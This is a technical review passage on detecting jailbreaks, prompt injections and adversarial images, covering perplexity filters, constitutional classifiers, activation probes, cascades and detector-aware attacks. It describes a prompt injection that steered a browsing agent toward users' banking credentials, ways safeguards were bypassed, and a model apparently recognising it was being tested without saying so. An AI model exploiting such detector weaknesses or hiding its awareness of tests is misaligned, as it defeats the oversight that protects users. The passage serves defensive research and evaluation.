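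In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a web page with hidden text that directed Perplexity's Comet, an AI agent that browses the web, to the user's banking site to extract login details. The user is the victim in this kind of attack. The hidden instruction may look harmless by itself ("open this page") and be a problem only because it comes from someone with no right to give it. Training a detector to recognise dangerous chemistry would not teach it to flag such an instruction. The evidence below concerns jailbreaks and openly harmful requests, so it gives little indication of how well these detectors would catch injections.

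A misuse detector should flag a harmful request even if the user makes no attempt to trick the model, so its equivalent of a clean input is a harmless request. The hardest requests to recognize as harmless are those on the same subject as harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) calls these "hard negatives". One of its examples asks how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked, which a security student might well want to know.

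### Perplexity filters

The perplexity filters of 2023 looked only for manipulation. Zou, Wang and colleagues had just published GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply when added to a prompt. The strings mostly looked like gibberish, and a language model can measure this because it assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with $T$ tokens is

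$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big).$$

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 have a perplexity of about 4. If each had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000. A filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above some threshold.

Averaging perplexity over a long prompt can hide a short adversarial string. If 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000 follow 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 16. Checking the prompt in short stretches fixes this, but nothing comparable helps against an attack written in fluent prose, which other language models can now produce. The filter also misses plainly worded harmful questions, which have ordinary perplexity, and it may flag a harmless list of part numbers because its perplexity is high. Much like the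 image detectors that look for noise, the filter depends on a side effect that the attacker doesn't need.

### Classifiers that read the prompt and the answer

A guard classifier is a separate model that judges the content itself. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, build theirs from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content written in ordinary language. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. The researchers use a language model without safety training to write questions and answers for each kind. They then translate and paraphrase these, turn some into jailbreak attempts, and add a large amount of harmless text. Finally, they fine-tune language models on all this data to separate harmful from harmless content. To cover a new danger, they can edit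 the list and generate new data.

Two classifiers guard the model. The input classifier judges the prompt. The output classifier judges the answer as the model writes it, predicting at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Users see each token as it appears, so the system can stop an answer but can't take one back. The training reflects this. If $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate at token $t$, the training objective uses

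$$\hat p_t = (1-\omega)\,p_t + \omega \max_{s \le t} p_s,$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Towards the end, estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 count as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, because a high estimate would already have stopped the answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

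The prototype would have been unusable, however, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, a later version refused about 19 more than the unguarded model did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It required 23.7% more computation. Its classifiers were smaller and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks and found that it blocked over 95% of them, while the unguarded model blocked 14%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on the version with the low refusal rate. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of subjects, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

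They also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts to see what each part contributed. A model trained to refuse harmful requests gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%, probably because many participants had altered the questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous. For images, a small ε prevents this problem.

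Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues mention a reported jailbreak that looked universal, but they trace it to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. These may be different events. The fault shows that a detector can work correctly and still provide no protection if the surrounding system responds too late.

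### Probes on the model's own activations

Checking every conversation with a second language model can double the cost if the second is as large as the first. A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses the activations the protected model has already computed, like the hidden-layer detectors for images. If $h_t$ is the hidden representation at token $t$, a linear probe computes a score and a probability of harm:

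$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For example, if the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is −1, the score is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

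A probe gives one score per token, and the operator needs one decision per prompt or answer. The simplest way to pool the scores is to average them. Another is to take the highest, and a third is to take the highest average over a short window of $M$ neighbouring tokens:

$$\max_t \frac1M \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose that a text has 1,000 tokens, that harmless ones normally score −1, and that the detector flags anything above 0. The text might contain a harmful passage of ten tokens scoring 5 each, or it might be harmless apart from one stray token that happens to score 5:

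| Text | Average | Highest score | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful tokens in a row | −0.94 | 5 | 5 |
| One stray token | −0.99 | 5 | −0.4 |

The overall average misses the harmful passage, and the highest score flags the harmless text. Only the window gets both right.

Cunningham and colleagues average over a 16-token window during training. At inference, they instead use a running average, $m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)m_{t-1}$, which requires storing only one number.

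They also had to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange, meaning the prompt and answer together. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. To avoid this, they weight the error at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates the text there:

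$$L = \sum_t a_t \,\text{CE}(y, \bar z_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the windowed average, $y$ is the label, CE is the cross-entropy and $\tau$ is a constant set to 1. With averages of −3, −3 and 2, the third position gets 98.7% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless without penalty, but a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a large loss.

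A probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of some 7,000 jailbreak attempts collected from red-teamers when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It did better than a small guard classifier and nearly as well as one about three times that size, but it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe did worse when it used fewer layers or left out either the averaging or the weighting.

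### When the prompt is a million tokens long

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained them on short prompts, then tested some on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code with a request somewhere inside. The results depended heavily on the pooling. "Disguised requests" are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to make them harder to recognise:

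| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Windowed attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
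| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average in which it has learned which tokens deserve weight. With learned vectors $q$ and $v$, and $y_t$ for the activations after a small neural network has processed them, its score is

$$\frac{\sum_t e^{q^\top y_t}\, v^\top y_t}{\sum_t e^{q^\top y_t}}.$$

This works in a short text but not in a very long one. If $q^\top y_t$ is 10 higher for one informative token than for each of the others, that token gets about 22,000 times the weight of any other. That is 96% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but about 2% in a text of 900,000.

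MultiMax uses several vectors $v$, finds the highest $v^\top y_t$ in the text for each, and adds these maxima. Length no longer dilutes the signal, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 900,000 positions had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the detector, 59% of harmless texts of that length would set it off. The windowed attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, takes an attention-weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest average. This compromise kept both missed detections and false alarms low on long prompts.

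The alternative is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way had a slightly lower overall error than the windowed probe (2.4% versus 2.6%), but training cost 22 times as much. The overall error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. This weighting suits a service whose users are nearly all harmless, and it partly explains the high miss rates.

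Used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had overall errors of 2.0% and 2.2%, lower than any of the probes tested by Kramár and colleagues, who nevertheless describe their best probes as outperforming language models. It would be fairer to say that a probe came close to the two models' error rates at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The selected probe missed twice as many disguised requests as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues call these attacks "adaptive", but they are closer to fixed attacks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, without feedback from the detector. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

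### A cheap detector that decides when to run an expensive one

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both combine a probe with a larger classifier in a cascade. The probe checks everything, and the larger classifier runs only when the probe's score calls for it. A false alarm by the probe then usually costs some computation and does not cause a refusal, so the operator can set its threshold low enough to catch most attacks. If the two detectors cost $C_1$ and $C_2$ per exchange, and the first passes on a share $r$, the average cost is

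$$C = C_1 + r\,C_2.$$

Before they used probes, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two guard classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second on every exchange. The first stage accounted for about three quarters of that. Replacing the first classifier with a probe makes the first stage's compute, $C_1$, almost zero. The probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges, so the total falls to about 0.055, which accounts for the eightfold reduction they report.

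The final system, designed to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, also uses the probe's score at the second stage, adding 0.55 times that score to 0.45 times the classifier's. Averaging helps when errors are independent, and the probe's and classifier's errors are more independent than those of two guard classifiers. The guard classifier also now scores an answer together with the question, since an answer may be hard to interpret alone.

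The table compares the four systems they tested. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Added computation (earlier design = 100) | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
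| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

If the earlier design increased computation by the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new design would increase it by less than 1%. In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen still cited the older figure of over 20% as an obstacle to monitoring AI agents.

The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier design, its 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average. Even if every query were an independent attempt, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference between the last two systems could easily be due to chance. The bounties, questions and protected models also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues can fairly claim that the new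 system resisted an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without yielding a universal jailbreak, while using a small fraction of the computation. However, determined attackers have got past safeguards of this kind. For example, expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper overstates the improvement, because their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. The 0.05% rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, during which the system scored conversations without acting on the result. Over 99% of the exchanges that the probe passed on were not refused in the end. An average over all traffic can also hide a higher refusal rate for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that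 refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so a working chemist may be refused much more often than 1 time in 2,000.

DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends only the prompts in between to a larger language model. Anthropic's system sends every high-scoring exchange to the larger model. DeepMind's rule avoids running the larger model on obvious attacks, but it leaves the probe's highest-scoring false alarms uncorrected. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. In both designs, an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the larger model, so the whole system misses it. Google has since put probes for cyberattack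 misuse into the public version of Gemini.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Researchers at Anthropic are also working on tools that describe a model's activations in words, which could reveal problems that nobody had thought to train a probe for. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that reading activations is becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their output may miss more. Lindsey therefore wants to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations, partly to catch misbehaviour by the model itself.

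*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that puts activations into words. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The tool resembles the autoencoders that Wójcik and colleagues placed between a classifier's layers, except that the compressed version is text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods, a sensible precaution because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

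## Do detectors hold against an attacker who knows about them?

Most of the high detection rates so far were measured against fixed attacks, and detectors usually did much worse when the attacker took them into account. How much worse depends partly on the attacker's knowledge, so evaluators have to specify that knowledge first.

### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner proposed a scale in 2017 that much of the later literature uses. As Xu and colleagues summarise it, all three attackers know the protected network, and they differ in what they know about the detector:

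- A zero-knowledge attacker has no knowledge of the detector, so the attack is a fixed one.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector but has to estimate how it behaves.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the detector's parameters.

The more familiar term "white-box" is ambiguous between these attackers. NIST counts detector-aware attacks as white-box, but Gao and colleagues used the term for attacks that ignored their detector.

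For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, an informed attacker wants an altered image $x'$ that satisfies

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y, \qquad s(x') < \tau, \qquad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f_k$ is the protected network's probability for class $k$, $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ is its threshold. One such image proves that the system fails on $x$. A failed search proves much less, because a better search might have found one. Unless there is a mathematical guarantee, a measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true one.

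Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They allow the defender a small secret, as in cryptography, if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The secret key in Osakabe and colleagues' detector may not qualify, because replacing a leaked key presumably means training a new robust classifier.

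Since 2017, researchers have retested published detectors using attacks that took the detector into account, and they have broken many of them. In an early study cited by Aldahdooh and colleagues, they broke all ten. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still describes heuristic detectors as routinely bypassed.

### A verifier that trains on informed attacks

In a November 2026 study, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a detector, the verifier, on attacks that took it into account, as Metzen and colleagues had done when retraining theirs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far first trained an 18-layer ResNet classifier on 70% of the training data and froze it. The verifier started as an exact copy of this classifier, so it initially had all the same weaknesses.

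During training, the researchers alter each image by up to 8/255 so that the frozen classifier predicts a chosen wrong class and the verifier has trouble recognising the right one. The verifier then learns to give the altered image its original label. Because the researchers make new altered images as the verifier improves, the training keeps targeting its current weaknesses. With $\tilde x$ as the altered image, the training loss is

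$$L = \ell(g(x), y) + 1.5\,\ell(g(\tilde x), y) + 0.5\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x)\big).$$

The first two terms are the verifier $g$'s cross-entropies on the clean and altered images. The third, called distillation, penalises differences between the verifier's and the frozen classifier's probabilities on clean images. If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0 when the verifier gives them the same probabilities and about 0.23 when it gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

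The altered images also have to resemble the wrong class inside the network. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far chose up to 256 activations from late layers that best separated genuine members of the class from adversarial images aimed at it. They recorded each activation's median $\mu_j$ and spread $\rho_j$ on clean images, and call the result an activation signature. An image with activations $a_j$ lies at a distance from the signature of

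$$d = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} h\!\left(\frac{a_j-\mu_j}{\rho_j}\right), \qquad h(q) = \begin{cases} q^2/2 & |q|<1 \\ |q|-\tfrac12 & |q|\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

If three activations are 0.5, 1 and 3 spreads away from their medians, they contribute 0.125, 0.5 and 2.5, which average to a distance of about 1.04. During training, a penalty favours altered images that are close to the wrong class's signature and further from other classes' signatures.

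The finished detector doesn't need the signatures. Each image passes once through each network, and the score is one minus the verifier's probability for the classifier's prediction. Each predicted class has its own threshold because clean scores can differ between classes. Suppose the 95th percentile of clean scores is 0.7 for images labelled "cat" and 0.3 for those labelled "truck". A shared threshold of 0.5 would flag too many clean images labelled "cat" and miss attacked images labelled "truck" that score between 0.3 and 0.5, which is unusually high for that class.

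### How many attacks got through

The tests covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, with three training runs for each. Every evaluation used 1,000 adversarial images that had made the classifier predict a chosen wrong class, with 100 for each class. The attacker had full knowledge of both networks. These are the averages for PGD, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and for a version of CW with an L2 budget of 3.0:

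| Dataset and attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.791 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| SVHN, PGD | 0.808 | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.799 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.645 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, CW | 0.715 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10, CW | 0.879 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

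The bypass rate and the share caught at 5% don't quite add up to 100%, probably because the bypass rate uses the separate thresholds for each class. The bypass rate is also an average over target classes, so it might be higher for an attacker who accepts any wrong label and could choose the class on which the verifier is weakest.

Two other L-infinity attacks, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far had not used in training, gave nearly the same results as PGD. Across all three attacks and datasets, the bypass rate was between 51.2% and 57.5%. But both new attacks are similar to PGD, which weakens this evidence of generalisation. One was APGD, a version of PGD, and the other started from AutoAttack's images but finished with PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing several nearly identical attacks adds little.

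The L2 results vary much more, and image size may explain a good part of this. An L2 distance of 3.0, spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image, changes each value by about 14 brightness steps, while the L-infinity budget allows only 8. STL-10 photographs are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the same L2 distance changes each value by fewer than 5 steps. So the L2 budget was probably looser than the L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but tighter on STL-10, the one dataset where the verifier did better against CW than against PGD. If so, these tests can't show how much of the failure comes from the change of norm rather than the larger budget.

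The CW results also show that a detector can have an AUC well above 0.5 and still catch fewer attacks than random flagging would. On CIFAR-10, the verifier caught 2.7% of the attacks, while flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught 5%. This can happen when an attack lowers the score just enough for the detector to accept the image. If every adversarial image scored higher than exactly 70% of clean images, the AUC would be 0.70, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of clean images would catch none of the adversarial ones.

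### Why the other detectors did worse than chance

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared the verifier with four simpler detectors, again using attacks aimed at each detector's own score. The activation classifier in the table is a logistic regression on the network's hidden activations:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUC / bypass | SVHN, AUC / bypass | STL-10, AUC / bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.027 / 99.4% | 0.091 / 97.2% | 0.016 / 99.9% |
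| Energy | 0.019 / 99.3% | 0.070 / 97.0% | 0.012 / 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.006 / 100% | 0.162 / 97.0% | 0.118 / 99.7% |
| Activation classifier | 0.030 / 98.0% | 0.083 / 98.6% | 0.370 / 100% |

Some clean images get fairly high scores because they are blurred or unusual. An attacker who can lower an attacked image's score may push it below the scores of nearly all clean images, which brings the AUC close to 0. Suppose five clean images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and five attacked ones score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.15. The attacked image scores higher in only 2 of the 25 clean-attacked pairs, so the AUC is 0.08.

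An AUC of 0.37 can be as bad for an operator as one of 0.006. The activation classifier had the higher AUC on STL-10 but still accepted every attacked image, because a detector accepts any image that scores below its threshold, no matter how far below.

The Mahalanobis detector in these tests used a diagonal covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies but not which activations vary together. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, it would have treated the representations (1, 1) and (1, −1) as equally unusual. Lee and colleagues' full method uses the covariances and combines several layers, so it might have been harder to fool, but we can't tell from these tests how much harder.

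### Where the verifier's advantage came from

When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out the verifier's training on attacked images, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, and its bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Without that training, the second network gave almost no protection. This is unsurprising because the verifier began as a copy of the classifier, and without attacked images, little in its training would have given it different weaknesses. An auxiliary model with a different architecture might have started out better, but Han and colleagues' vision transformer also lost most of its advantage on CIFAR-10 when an attack targeted both models.

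The activation signatures made detection worse. Removing them raised the AUC against PGD from 0.791 to 0.832 on CIFAR-10 and lowered the bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1%. In a paired comparison on SVHN, removing them raised the AUC from 0.805 to 0.855. However, the signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images, more on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN.

One likely reason is that the signatures make the training attack milder, since an altered image that must also resemble the wrong class internally can't be quite as hard for the verifier as one that only has to fool both networks. Milder training attacks tend to help clean accuracy and hurt robustness. An operator who cares mainly about catching attacks could leave out the signatures, which would also simplify the method. Leaving out distillation instead kept the AUC about the same but lowered the verifier's clean accuracy.

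The study shows that training a verifier on informed attacks helps substantially against similar attacks, but not that the result is good enough to rely on. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.0% of clean images, and about 57% of attacks on correctly classified images got past the verifier, so robust accuracy with detection is roughly 40% at most. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also cite theoretical work suggesting that detection can be nearly as hard as robust classification.

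### What a credible test has to report

The first requirement for testing a detector is an attack aimed at that detector. Carlini and colleagues call success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence a "bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against them. They now regret not making this clear, because later papers cited their work to justify using only such attackers.

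Even an informed attack may fail because of a mistake in the test. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to check for this. They keep most of the defended network but replace its last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial version within the budget. They then run the original evaluation on this weakened network. If the attack succeeds on fewer than 95% of the images, its failure on the real defence is little evidence that the defence works.

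An evaluation of a detector has to pass two versions of the check. The attack must find planted adversarial images that the detector accepts in one version, and planted images that it flags in the other. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed, including all three that involved detectors. One of those three was the original evaluation of Roth and colleagues' noise test.

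Another of the three detectors had a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The attack in its original evaluation ignored the detector and succeeded on only 26% of images in one check and 63% in the other. When Zimmermann and colleagues used an attack that passed both checks, robust accuracy fell below 12%. The checks can be wrong, since two flawed evaluations passed them and some attacks that did break a defence failed them, so passing is best treated as a minimum requirement.

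Carlini and colleagues also recommend simpler checks: the attack should succeed more often as its budget grows, and every time once the budget is large enough. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that their attacks made the classifier predict the intended wrong class in 96.4% to nearly 100% of cases, with every image staying within its budget.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, published by the same researchers a month before the verifier study, reported an AUC of 0.741 for a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 under detector-aware PGD. In the verifier study, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 0.006. The two studies protected different networks, and CLIP-style embeddings may be harder to disguise. But the earlier paper gives no success rate for its detector-aware attacks, so a weaker attack could also explain the gap. *GraphRectify*, by the same researchers,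 also used detector-aware attacks, so its AUCs should likewise be checked against the attacks' success rates.

A test also needs attacks and norms that the detector didn't train on. Without the CW results, the verifier would have seemed to stop over 40% of informed attacks on every dataset. The study mentions a further L2 test using PGD but doesn't give the figures, which could have shown whether the poor results were specific to CW.

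Finally, researchers have to compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, because a detector can stop every attack by flagging every input. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a detector meant to protect two web-browsing AI agents from malicious pop-ups. Retraining it on the attack pages reduced the share of successful attacks from 91.5% and 87.0% to zero. But false alarms on harmless pages rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and to 76.7% for the other. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

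Researchers should measure the false-positive rate on inputs like those the system will receive. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested detectors that identify jailbreaks from the internal signals of four language models. With thresholds set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model.

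Resetting the thresholds on real prompts largely fixed this, but a detector with a high AUC could still miss most attacks. For one family of jailbreaks against Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the prompts. Most of their scores lay just below the threshold, and letting the measured false-positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught them all. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, no detector that used the models' internal signals caught more than 41.6% of prompts on average across the twelve families, although average AUCs reached 0.962. All of these were fixed attacks, so an attacker who knows about the detector should do at least as well. Detection rates should also be reported for each family, because an average can hide one that nearly always gets through.

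The choice of random seed can also make a detector look better than it is. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 seeds for each language model. The seed in MTK's published settings gave the best average AUC for three of the models and the second best for the fourth. They don't infer why MTK's developers chose those seeds, but the result is a good reason to report several runs, as the verifier study does.

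### Does imperfect detection still raise the attacker's costs?

A detector that stops 43% of informed attacks might still be worthwhile if each failure has consequences for the attacker. The case for using it is strongest when the attacker can't inspect the detector and needs many successes. As with the novice in Sharma and colleagues' argument, the attacker would be very unlikely to succeed ten times in a row. If each image had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability would be about 0.4%.

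The same figures are much less reassuring against an attacker who needs only one success. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 82% with two attempts and nearly 99% with five. An attacker with full access can avoid any refusals by privately checking which images the detector accepts. For that attacker, 57% is roughly the share of attempts that can succeed, and the detector only adds computation and forces them to abandon some images.

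If operators penalized failed attacks by blocking accounts after a refusal, they could also block many honest users, because the verifier refuses 5.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If those refusals were independent, an honest user who sent 20 images would have about a 68% chance of at least one refusal. Where attacks are rare, a single refusal is therefore poor evidence that a user is an attacker.

Looking for patterns across a user's queries is more promising. An attacker without access to the network's weights often has to send many similar images to find one that works, and some detectors record queries to spot this. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an informed attack got past its detector only by adding substantial noise to the image. The paper argues that any other informed attack would need similarly large changes, but it did not test this.

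Detectors can also make attacks harder by forcing attackers to make larger changes to the input, as Sperl and colleagues' hidden-layer detector did on CIFAR-10. A bypass rate at one budget can't show this effect. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the budget, and comparing that curve with and without the detector would show how much harder the detector makes the attack. The verifier study tests only one budget for each norm, so its results don't show how much more an attacker has to change an image when the verifier is present.

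## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

Detection has only a limited advantage over robust classification, as Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. With unlimited computing time, whatever a detector achieves against changes of size ε, a classifier can achieve against changes of size ε/2, and the reverse is also true. Researchers have often assumed that detection is easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an input, while a robust classifier has to recover the right answer.

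### Two measures of failure

Tramèr measures failure as a share of inputs and calls this share a risk. For a classifier $f$ that always returns a label, the robust risk at budget ε is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat x)\ne y\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over clean inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. An input counts as a failure if any allowed change to it produces a wrong label.

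Now let $g$ be a protected network and its detector together, which return either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. Their robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{g(x)\ne y \ \text{ or } \ g(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big].$$

Rejecting the clean version counts as a failure, so a system can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Subtracting each risk from 1 gives robust accuracy and robust accuracy with detection.

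### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's first theorem starts with a system $g$ whose robust risk with detection at ε is β. From it, one can build a classifier $f$ whose robust risk at ε/2 is at most β, and whose error on clean inputs is no higher than that of $g$. Given an input $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run $g$ on $\hat x$. If $g$ accepts it, return the label.
2. If $g$ rejects it, search every input within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that $g$ accepts, and return the label of that input. If there is none, guess.

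To see why this works, take a clean input $x$ on which $g$ succeeds at budget ε, and let an attacker move it to $\hat x$, at most ε/2 away. If $g$ accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within ε of $x$. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and $g$ accepts it. The search may come across some other input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

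$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

So $x'$ is also within ε of $x$, and since $g$ accepts it, its label must be correct too. The classifier therefore succeeds at ε/2 on every input where $g$ succeeds at ε.

Images made only of pure black (0) and pure white (1) pixels illustrate the factor of two. A detector can reject any image that contains a shade of grey, so no L-infinity change smaller than 1 will evade it. A classifier can round each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1, which undoes any change smaller than 0.5. With a budget of exactly 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, which a detector can still reject but no classifier can trace back to the original image.

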